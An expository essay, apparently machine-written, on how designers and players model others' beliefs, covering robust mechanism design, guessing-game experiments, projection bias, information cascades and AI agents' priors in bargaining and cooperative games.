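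In a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, the equilibrium is for each to bid half their value, so the proxy halves whatever value the bidder reports. If the bidder truthfully reports a value of 0.8, the proxy bids 0.4. A bidder who knows that the rival never bids above 0.25 would do better to report 0.5, so that the proxy bids 0.25. The bidder no longer has to model the rival, but only because the proxy's programmer has already assumed a model, and reporting truthfully is no longer a best response when that model is wrong.

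### Betting on what the bidders believe

A designer can be wrong about the players without giving them a reason to lie. In *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981), a seller with no use for the object faces one buyer whose value is uniform on 0 to 100. The seller's best policy is to set a price of 50, which brings in 25 on average. If the value is actually uniform on 0 to 60, this price brings in only about 8 on average, while a price of 30 would bring in 15. The mistake lowers the seller's revenue but doesn't change the buyer's best response, which is still to buy whenever its value is above the price.

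The trouble starts when a seller tries to exploit the bidders' beliefs. In another of Myerson's examples, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and the two values match two thirds of the time. A bidder with a value of 100 therefore gives its rival a 2/3 chance of also having 100, while a bidder with 10 gives it 1/3. The seller uses these rules:

| | Rival reports 100 | Rival reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
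| **Bidder reports 100** | Half the time, buys for 100 | Buys for 100 |
| **Bidder reports 10** | Pays 30 and gets nothing | Receives 15 and, half the time, buys for 10 |

A bidder who reports 10 must accept a side bet that costs 30 if the rival reports 100 and pays 15 otherwise. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth −30 × 1/3 + 15 × 2/3 = 0 on average. For a bidder whose value is 100 but who reports 10, it is worth −30 × 2/3 + 15 × 1/3 = −15. The lie also gives that bidder a 1/6 chance of buying the object for 90 less than its value, which is worth 90 × 1/6 = 15, so the lie gains nothing overall. The seller's average revenue is 70, which equals the object's average value to the bidder who values it most, so the bidders make no profit on average even though they know their values and the seller doesn't.

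Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can capture the full surplus. In the Bayesian version, the seller can do so if no type's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Almost every prior with enough possible outcomes to bet on meets this condition. The result is hard to believe because it implies that private information is usually worth nothing to the person who has it.

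In Myerson's example, the seller has to know the bidders' beliefs precisely. If a bidder with a value of 100 thinks the chance that its rival also has a value of 100 is 0.60 instead of 0.67, it expects to gain 6 by lying. If a bidder with a value of 10 thinks the chance of facing a rival with a value of 100 is 0.40 instead of 0.33, it expects to lose 3 on the side bet and doesn't take part. The auction also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller gives away the object plus 20. Myerson shows that a different set of payments can rule this out.

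A larger bet can allow for some uncertainty about what bidders believe. Suppose the seller knows only that a bidder with 10 puts the chance of a strong rival between 0.30 and 0.36, and that a bidder with 100 puts it between 0.60 and 0.70. A bet that costs the bidder 48 if the rival is strong and pays 27 otherwise still keeps both honest, although the seller gives away a little whenever the first bidder's figure is below 0.36. If the ranges overlap, so that both bidders might put the chance at 0.50, no bet can work, because any bet the honest bidder would accept at that figure is also acceptable to the liar. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, prove more generally that the seller can extract the full surplus when uncertainty about beliefs is small, but not when it is large. When beliefs overlap enough, the seller can do no better than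 offer everybody the same contract.

Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, in *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, computed how fast the advantage disappears. They let groups of buyers with different values share the same belief, so that a bet could reveal a buyer's group but not the buyer's value within it. As the groups grew, the best possible revenue quickly fell to what a simple minimum price would bring in. They think this helps to explain why hardly anyone has used such a mechanism.

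*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who can draw a few samples from the real distribution of values doesn't need to know that distribution exactly in advance. But the bidders still need to know it, and no amount of sampling by the seller will correct what they believe.

A designer that keeps learning may still fail to correct its own model. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025), an evaluator is certain of a wrong figure for people's average ability and uses their results to estimate how productive their effort is. Closer assessment makes people work harder. In a simple version with made-up numbers, the average result equals average ability plus *hβ*², where *h* is how closely the evaluator assesses and *β* is how productive effort is. The true average ability is 0 and the true *β*² is 1, but the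 evaluator is sure that average ability is 0.1. With *h* = 0.5, the average result is 0.5. The evaluator attributes only 0.4 of this to effort, so it infers that *β*² is 0.8. If it decides that effort is hardly worth encouraging and cuts *h* to 0.2, the average result falls to 0.2 and its estimate of *β*² falls to 0.5. An evaluator that underrates ability overestimates *β*² instead, but it responds by assessing more closely, which shrinks the error.

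### Rules that work for any beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, such as the probabilities one agent assigns to another's preferences. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) quotes him as expecting progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". He had earlier asked for "belief-free" trading rules.

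Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, made this precise by requiring a mechanism to work on every type space, that is, for any beliefs and higher-order beliefs the players might have. They compared this requirement with *ex post* incentive compatibility, under which truthful reporting is a best response whatever the others' types are, provided the others also report truthfully. When each player knows its own value, *ex post* incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness.

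An ex post rule works for all beliefs. A designer could instead ask the players for their beliefs as well as their values and adjust the rules to the answers. Bergemann and Morris show that this doesn't help if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of values, or can set payments freely. In those cases, a rule that works for all beliefs has to be an ex post one. Asking for beliefs can help in some other cases, including some in which the payments have to add up to zero.

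A designer who has a rough estimate of the players' beliefs can also use it without relying on it completely. *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) found in experiments that rules designed this way could do significantly better than traditional ones when the bidder's value was correlated with something the seller could check.

### What robustness costs

Outside auctions, strategy-proof rules can be hard to find. Suppose nine people vote on A, B and C, and the option with the most votes wins. One voter likes C best and A least. This voter thinks the other eight are split evenly between A and B, and so votes for B. In fact, three of the others vote for A, two for B and three for C. The vote for B produces a three-way tie, when a vote for C would have elected C.

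Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order and the voting rule doesn't use chance, then the only strategy-proof rule is to let one fixed person decide. That person doesn't need a model of the other voters, but nobody else's wishes count. The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction because bidders are assumed to have a narrower range of preferences. They all prefer to pay less, and a bidder who loses doesn't care who wins.

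The payments that make a rule strategy-proof can require an outside subsidy. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. If the two trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, the average gain is 1/6. A strategy-proof rule can achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. But an outsider then has to cover the difference, which also averages 1/6, the entire gain from trade.

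Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can achieve every worthwhile trade if both parties are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money. This holds even for Bayesian rules, so the loss comes from private information, not from requiring robustness. Each side holds out for a better price, much as a monopolist does. Bulow and Roberts, in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, analyse this kind of exchange using standard monopoly theory.

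The best Bayesian rule in this example produces a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. It captures 84% of the possible gain, but it relies on both parties having the right beliefs about each other. A strategy-proof rule without outside money amounts to setting a price in advance and letting each side take it or leave it. At a price of 0.5, this captures 75%, so the designer gives up another 9 percentage points to avoid depending on what the parties believe.

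### When others know something about your value

A bidder for an oil field may not know what the field is worth, and its rivals may have test results of their own. In such cases, bidders need to model one another even in a second-price auction.

Suppose two bidders each privately see an amount between 0 and 1, the prize is worth the sum of the two amounts, and the winner pays the loser's bid. If the rival bids twice its own amount, the best response is to do the same. A bidder who sees 0.4 and bids 0.8 then wins only when the rival has seen less than 0.4, and always pays less than the prize is worth. But suppose the rival is overexcited and bids four times its amount. If it sees 0.18, it bids 0.72, and the bidder who bid 0.8 wins and pays 0.72 for a prize worth 0.58.

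Bidding double is an ex post equilibrium because it is a best response whatever amount the rival has seen. It isn't a best response to every strategy the rival might use, so a bidder has to know how the rival turns information into a bid, much as A needed to know what evidence led to B's detour. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2009 that a planner can get very close to the outcome it wants without knowing anybody's beliefs, if ex post incentive compatibility holds and players' preferences don't depend too much on one another's information.

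Even ex post rules become scarce when each player's information has several dimensions and affects the others' values. According to *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel and colleagues, 2006), the only ex post rules in this setting that don't use chance, except in special cases, are those that choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. A designer who uses Bayesian rules instead has to choose a model of what the bidders know, and the best auction varies widely with this choice (Brooks and Du, 2021).

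### People who misreport anyway

A strategy-proof rule protects people from their wrong models of others only if they report truthfully, and many don't. Israel assigns applicants to graduate programmes in psychology by deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and a computer applies to the first position on it. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next position on their lists. This repeats until every applicant either has a place or has reached the end of their list. Being rejected by one position doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the next, so an applicant never gains by ranking a favourite position lower.

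Some programmes offered the same place with and without funding. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 applicants' lists that included an unfunded position in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, over 19%, the applicant did not put the funded position first. The organisers had told applicants in many ways that it was safe to rank honestly, that nobody would publish the lists and that the funding had no conditions.

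Weaker applicants misreported more often. Perhaps they thought that asking for money would make the programme less likely to accept them, which would be a misunderstanding of the rule. Some may have wanted to avoid disappointment. Misreporting also does no harm to an applicant with no chance of funding, so 19% overstates how many people harmed themselves.

In the experiments in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, correcting lower-ranked students' overconfidence about their chances of admission often led them to misreport their preferences more. Under a strategy-proof rule, a student's chances shouldn't affect the list they submit, but these students seem to have used their chances to decide which schools were worth listing.

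Li looks for rules under which honesty is obviously best. Honesty is *obviously dominant* if, from the point where it first diverges from any dishonest strategy, its worst possible result is at least as good as the dishonest strategy's best. One example is an auction in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. For a bidder who values the object at $10, quitting at $6 earns nothing, while staying until $10 can't lose money. Honesty is also best in a sealed second-price auction, but not obviously so, because an honest bid of $10 might lose while a bid of $11 might win the object for $5. To see that honesty is best, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

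Li tested this with 144 students in groups of four. In one game, the members of each group took prizes worth up to $1.25 in a random order. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games did not end as they would have if everyone had been honest. When they picked in turn from what was left, the figure was 7%. With prizes twelve times as large and only one round, the figures were 40% and 8%. The students all knew that everybody wanted the larger prizes, so their mistakes came from the rule itself and not from wrong beliefs about the others' preferences.

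Auctions showed a similar difference. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 with sealed bids and $1.77 with a rising price. But later auctions in a Berlin laboratory cast doubt on Li's explanation. When bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock play them out, their errors fell about half as much as in the full rising-price auction, even though honest bidding was no more obvious by Li's definition. Most of the remaining improvement came from seeing rivals drop out.

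Obvious rules are also rare. Those for selling a single object are essentially all variants of the rising-price auction. Li cites a proof that for some school priorities, no obvious version of deferred acceptance exists. A designer who wants the outcome of deferred acceptance may therefore have to rely on explaining the rule better.

### Choosing what an AI agent believes

Auctioneers and school authorities have to take people's beliefs as they are, but the developer of an AI agent can influence the agent's beliefs, including its prior, the initial probabilities it assigns to what other agents want and will do. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* treats this influence as part of a developer's move in a game where each developer chooses an agent and receives that agent's payoff. Agents from different developers won't have a common prior unless someone arranges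 it.

In the main example, one agent demands resources worth 2 from another and threatens damage worth 10 (the numbers are made up). Some threateners have bound themselves to carry out the threat, and others are bluffing. The target gives in if it thinks the chance of a binding threat is above 20% (2/10). It thinks the chance is 15%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 35%. The threatener therefore expects the target to give in and binds itself. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which harms both.

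This could not happen with a common prior. If both used 35%, the target would pay, and if both used 15%, the threatener would see no point in threatening. A common prior prevents the damage but not the extortion, and the two developers want different priors. The target's developer would like its agent to be very sceptical of threats, provided threateners can see this. The agent would then have the same advantage as the firm whose wrong belief about prices made its rival cut back. But if the other developer has built a threatener that is sure everyone gives in, the two agents will fight.

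The developers could avoid the problem by building one agent together, or by agreeing in advance on the complete design of both agents. A commenter on the post objected that developers who can coordinate that closely would deploy a single agent, and that the real difficulty is not knowing whom one's agent will meet. Others replied that developers might agree on some things but not on everything. This possibility supports a more modest remedy, a procedure for settling on a common prior only when the stakes are high.

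One such procedure would have both agents report their probabilities and take the average. If the target honestly reports 15% and the threatener 35%, the average is 25% and the target pays. If the target instead reports 0%, the average falls to 17.5% and the threat becomes pointless. The threatener can respond by reporting 100%, and soon neither report reflects what the agent believes. The post suggests that developers instead agree beforehand on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and use whichever probability fits best. If agents of this kind had carried out 6 of 40 refused threats, the best fit might be 15%. Neither agent can then gain by misreporting its beliefs. But a threatener that expects many more encounters could carry out a few unprofitable threats to raise the figure, just as people turn down money to build a reputation for refusing low offers.

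More capable agents won't necessarily come to agree by themselves. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that what works in bargaining depends on the other party, so agents that have met different opponents may learn different lessons. It still predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but argues that the usual reasons for confidence are weak.

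Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts from the division it considers fair, then offers a series of others, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent too. They should eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Because every concession also leaves the other agent worse off, neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

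The weak point of such rules is getting both agents to take part. An agent that is confident the other will back down may prefer to stay out, because if it joins, the other no longer has to fear a fight and can demand more. The other agent could promise not to raise its demand, but to check that promise, the first agent would have to know what the other would have demanded if the first had stayed out. It would therefore still need an accurate model of the other agent.

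## Experiments on how people model other people

To study how people model one another, experimenters need games in which a player's best choice depends on what the others do. A second-price auction is unsuitable because a bidder can do well without thinking about the other bidders.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to reason like that picks 22. Another step of the same reasoning gives 15, and each further step gives a lower number. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

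In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13. Their average first choice was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25. Nobody picked 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. When the target was half the average, another 48 people averaged 27, so players were responding to the rules and not just picking a number they liked.

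Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The median choice fell from about 33 to between 3 and 10 as people changed their starting point, but they still reasoned about as far from it as before. Nagel took the previous round's average as the starting point and counted steps from there. After an average of 30, for example, one step leads to 20 and two steps to 13. Two steps remained the most common depth in every later round.

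A player who picked 0 in the first round would have lost. Someone who could follow the argument all the way to 0, but expected the others to stop early, would have done well to pick 25. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) point out in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that researchers typically attribute such departures from game theory to limited ability. A player with a low opinion of the others' reasoning would make the same choices.

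### One and a half steps

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) changes the usual level-k scheme. Its players know the mix of people who reason less deeply than they do, but overlook anyone who reasons as deeply or more so. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland explain that players in either scheme can work out a best response in a finite number of steps because they expect others to reason less deeply.

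Camerer and his co-authors describe the mix of players by one number, the average number of steps they take. If that average is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and the rest take more. Players who take two steps think that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% pick 33. They expect an average of 40 and pick 27, not 22. The group would average about 34, not far from Nagel's 36.7.

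In 24 sets of data from guessing games, the estimated number of steps had a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3. It varied a good deal with who was playing:

| Group | People | Average choice | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
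| Readers who entered newspaper contests | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Several of these groups are small. The game theorists in the last row most often chose 0, the equilibrium, and those who did lost because their colleagues' choices put the target at about 13.

Across 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median was 1.55 steps of reasoning, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In some of these games, wrong models of others do little harm. In one, 12 players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is usually close to the market's capacity, even the first time, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said "looks like magic". Camerer and colleagues explain this by differences in how far players reason. Those who take no steps enter half the time, and those who reason further enter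 when they expect the others to leave room. Slightly too many people still enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

An average of 1.5 steps describes a population and may not predict how a particular person reasons. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, measured the same people's levels in different games. The levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games, but in another family they found virtually no correlation from game to game. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally did not predict a person's level either. The number of steps someone reasons ahead in one game can therefore be a poor guide to how far they will reason in another.

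### Revising a model of the opponent

Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002) studied how people change their model of one opponent over many games. Their games have up to three moves, as in this example with made-up payoffs:

| Where the game stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The game starts at A, where player 1 can stop or move to B. Player 2 can then stop or move to C, and from there player 1 can stop or move to D. A short-sighted player 2 compares B with C and moves to C, because player 2 gets 3 there and 2 at B. A player 2 who looks ahead sees that player 1 would continue from C to D, where player 2 gets only 1, and so stops at B. Player 1 should therefore move to B if player 2 is short-sighted and stop at A if player 2 looks ahead.

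Hedden and Zhang found that people began by assuming their opponent was short-sighted. Those who met an opponent who looked ahead gradually revised this assumption, though not all did so fully. This error is milder than the AI agent's certainty about its evaluation, because evidence could still correct it.

Zhang later argued that such results need not mean that people choose badly. According to UC Irvine's *Reflexive Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Games* (2019), the abstract of one of his talks, players may build a model of the other player from experience and context, without assuming full rationality or common knowledge, and then respond sensibly to its predictions.

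### A wrong belief or a wrong choice

Choices alone can't confirm Zhang's account. Someone who picks 33 in the guessing game may expect an average of 50 and have correctly taken two thirds of it, in which case their model of the other players is wrong. But they may instead expect an average of 33, which would be a better forecast, and have forgotten to take two thirds. In that case they have a good model of the others and have used it badly.

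Economists have a theory for each possibility. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players choose the best response to beliefs about others that may be wrong. In its main rival, quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but make mistakes, and a mistake is less likely the more it would reduce their payoff. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer put both theories into one framework in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. Their experiments produced significant evidence of noisy choice and, in some games, of players who underestimate the others, so neither theory is enough by itself.

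Experimenters can ask people what they expect an opponent to do instead of inferring it from their choices. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker did this in 2008 with 14 games in which each of two players had three options. On average, participants did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated a belief than when they chose an action. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from choices. Stated beliefs may also be misleading, because the question itself may prompt people to think about the opponent. Camerer and colleagues report that people sometimes reason further when experimenters ask for their beliefs, although Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking had mostly insignificant effects on later choices.

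In the two-player guessing game, a wrong model of the opponent can't explain choosing a number above 0. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so the lower number wins and 0 can never do worse than any other choice. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play this version twice, once with a target of two thirds of the average and once with a target of half. Only 16 picked 0 at least once. Yet 59 of the 72 found a winning number when they could see the choices of eight opponents in advance. Most could do the arithmetic but did not work out how a two-player game differs from one with more players.

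At least some of the shallow reasoning in guessing games occurs because players don't understand the game. To isolate the effect of beliefs about opponents, experimenters can keep the game and the player the same and change only the opponents. Marina Agranov and colleagues found in 2012 that people pick lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. Barak and Costa-Gomes had the same 72 students play a three-player game for £3, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

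Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the language models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would pick the same number and share the prize. More than a third of the zeros came from the one-sixth of students who had shown the strongest strategic reasoning.

Both language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had in fact picked 50. These were early systems, so their choice is weak evidence about current ones. The students could not discover their mistake from the result alone, because any number below 50, including 0, wins against two players who pick 50. A student could therefore win with a completely wrong model of the opponents.

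Everyone played against people first, so some may have picked lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. This effect should be smaller in three of the four sessions, where the matching game against people came after at least three other games. In those sessions, the difference in averages was 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, was borderline significant. The rise in zeros is the better supported of the two findings.

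### Using oneself as the model

In a 1990 study of projection, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of famous songs on a table and predict how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted 50%. The listeners recognised 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989) asked people who knew companies' actual earnings to predict the forecasts of people who didn't. The predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. Trading for money in a market reduced the bias by about half.

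Predicting other people's choices from one's own can be reasonable, though. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that about 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at about 33%. Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus. In 1989, Robyn Dawes argued that these estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives for a student whose only evidence is their own answer. If the student starts by considering every percentage equally likely, the expected share who would agree is two thirds after agreeing and one third after refusing. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement replied in 1994 with experiments in which people also saw other people's answers, and still gave their own far more weight than anyone else's.

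Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*, had participants classify images and repeatedly predict both their own performance and that of one other person. The two predictions were similar at first, but as participants learned more about how the other person had done, their predictions for that person moved away from their predictions for themselves. They still used their own experience to judge how hard each set of images was, which is sensible when both people face the same task.

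This framework can also explain why people tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. Suppose someone expects scores of about 60% on a quiz and gets 90%. They conclude that the quiz was easy, but because they are less sure about other people than about themselves, they might guess that others scored only 80%. If they had scored 20%, they might guess 35% for others. In both cases they move their estimate for others from 60% toward their own score, but only part of the way.

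*Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2013) models the projection of knowledge in games. Each player assigns some probability to an imaginary opponent who sees both players' private information, and the rest to the real opponent, then makes the best response to this mixture. The theory has two versions, which differ in whether people realise that others project too. Madarász cites a companion experiment in which people anticipated a great deal of projection by others and responded to it.

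Projection of this kind can make people misread each other's intentions. Take a simple case with made-up numbers. Judith and Paul would each like a closer friendship, and each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other would too. Speaking up is worth 1 if the other is interested and costs 3 if not, so it is worthwhile only above 75%. Both stay silent, and since Paul would have been silent either way, Judith should learn nothing from it. But suppose she feels there is a 20% chance that Paul can tell she is interested. An interested Paul would then have spoken, so she reads his silence as a sign of indifference, and her estimate falls to

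0.70 × 0.80 / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.65

If she treats every meeting as a new chance for him to notice, her estimate falls to 20% after ten silent meetings. Meanwhile, Paul reaches the same conclusion about her.

Madarász calls this false antagonism. He proves that repeated projection of any strength can prevent an investment that everybody wants, even when unbiased people would eventually make it. Each person ends up believing they alone want it. Opponents of an unpopular rule may likewise mistake one another's silence for support. But an *ex post* equilibrium, such as honest bidding in a second-price auction, remains an equilibrium when people project.

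### Accidents that look deliberate

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up something to provide the other with a larger benefit, and each does better in any single round by refusing, which is called defecting. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play it repeatedly, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate or accidental.

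Suppose a player has become 95% sure that their partner always means to cooperate, and otherwise thinks the partner always means to defect. When they see a defection, the probability that the partner is a cooperator becomes

0.95 × 1/8 / (0.95 × 1/8 + 0.05 × 7/8) ≈ 0.73

so an accident is still the likelier explanation. After a second defection in a row, the probability falls to 28%. It makes sense to overlook the first defection and respond to the second.

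Many participants did roughly that. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, they did so in 13% to 42%. Under the most common cooperative strategies, players punished only after two or three defections. Few people used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When two players use it, one accident sets off alternating punishments that last until another accident ends them.

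Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones in these games, and the successful ones overlooked a first defection, but this depended on the payoffs. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium and the most common and most profitable strategy. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, from 2016.

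Many people also seemed to defect constantly in the games where cooperation was profitable. Fudenberg and colleagues note that constant defection is a best response for someone who thinks most others do the same. They conclude that learning was incomplete, even though people typically met about 11 partners. Constant defectors may have had trouble discovering their error because partners who started out cooperative would soon have started punishing them.

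The instructions told everyone exactly how often accidents happened. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess, and their guesses differ. Psychologists study this in children with short stories in which, for example, a ball hits the child in the back and it is unclear whether the thrower meant it. Saying that the thrower did it on purpose is called hostile attribution. In 2002, Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues combined 41 studies of about 6,000 children and found a small average correlation, 0.17, between hostile attribution and aggressive behaviour. If half of all children were aggressive and half made hostile attributions, this correlation would mean that about 58% of those who made them were aggressive, compared with about 42% of the others.

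A larger analysis by Rogier Verhoef and colleagues in 2019, covering 111 studies and about 29,000 children, also found a positive link. The link varied widely between studies and was stronger when the situation engaged the children's emotions. Neither analysis can show how often the hostile readings were wrong, because the stories usually have no correct answer. A child whose classmates often throw balls at people on purpose has good reason to start out more suspicious. Aggressive children may also provoke more real hostility, which would make their suspicion partly a result of their aggression.

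### Following other people into error

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested information cascades in the laboratory. An urn held either two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, or the reverse. Students in groups of six took turns to draw one ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. They were paid if they were right. Sometimes the earlier announcements made it rational to ignore one's own draw. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which this happened, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

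People nevertheless join cascades less readily than they should in theory. In 2010, Weizsäcker pooled the data from 13 experiments of this type. To earn the most, participants should have gone against their own draw whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds against it were more than two to one. This reluctance cost them money, but it helped later players by revealing more of the draws.

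In these experiments, everybody knows who has seen whose choice, but in ordinary life people often can't tell whether an opinion rests on evidence or on someone else's opinion. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people separate the two. Participants had to work out which of two imaginary planets they had landed on. On one, two thirds of the fish were red and the rest blue, and on the other the proportions were reversed. Over ten rounds, they occasionally caught a fish, saw how confident two other players were about the planet, and gave their own judgement.

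Suppose player 1 catches a red fish. Player 2 catches a blue one and leans towards the blue planet. Player 3 sees player 2's judgement, later catches a red fish, and ends up undecided. If player 1 takes the others' judgements at face value, player 2's opinion cancels out the red fish and player 3's adds nothing. A more careful player 1 infers that player 3 must have caught a red fish to be undecided after seeing player 2's judgement, so the players have caught two red fish and one blue.

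In the first experiment, 146 people played alongside two simulated players. One group learned that the third player could see the second player's judgements, which made red the more likely planet, but only 34% of them chose red at the end. Across the whole experiment, a simple rule that took judgements at face value and tended to stick to earlier answers best described 48% of participants, while a version of the careful rule best described 24%. In the second experiment, 42 groups of three real people played together. When participants knew that one player could see another's judgements, the simple rule best described 62% of them and the careful rule 10%.

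Taking hearsay at face value was not always worse than reasoning carefully about it. In a third experiment, participants did not know who could see whose judgements. Fränken and colleagues gave the real players' judgements to a simulated careful learner, which assumed that these players were careful too. Most were not, so its model of its sources was wrong. Where one player could in fact see another's judgements, the simulated learner leaned slightly towards the wrong planet on average, while people in the same position leaned slightly towards the right one. This is weak evidence that simple rules work better in general, because the condition had only 21 groups and only about half of the people chose the right planet.

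The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported in 2006, tested how people follow others' choices. On a website, 14,341 visitors listened to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no download counts. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could rank almost anywhere.

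Following the crowd to a song isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may enjoy listening to what others listen to. Salganik and Watts therefore ran a cleaner test with 12,207 people, published in 2008. They let real download counts build up and then reversed them, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and the most popular appeared to be the least. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs climbed back towards the top. Visitors could listen before they downloaded, so each had some evidence of their own, and for the best songs this evidence eventually outweighed the false counts. The false counts also led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

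## Experiments on how AI agents predict and interpret each other

Researchers have more control over AI agents than over people. They can choose whom an agent practises with, write another player's beliefs into its instructions, and record what happens inside it as it decides. Two results from before researchers began using language models as players show problems that recur in the newer experiments.

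### Expecting a copy of oneself

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. They trained AI agents by self-play, meaning that each agent practised only with copies of itself. The agents worked very well with their copies but much worse with people. Self-play had in effect taught them to project their own behaviour onto their partners. For example, if an agent's copies always went round the counter clockwise, the agent would never have needed a plan for a partner who came the other way.

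Carroll and colleagues pointed out that this matters less in games of pure conflict. An agent with an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker loses nothing when its opponent plays worse than expected, but in a shared kitchen an unexpected move can spoil the plan for both cooks. They therefore recorded people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and trained a new agent to work with that program. The new agent generally did better with real people than the self-play agents did.

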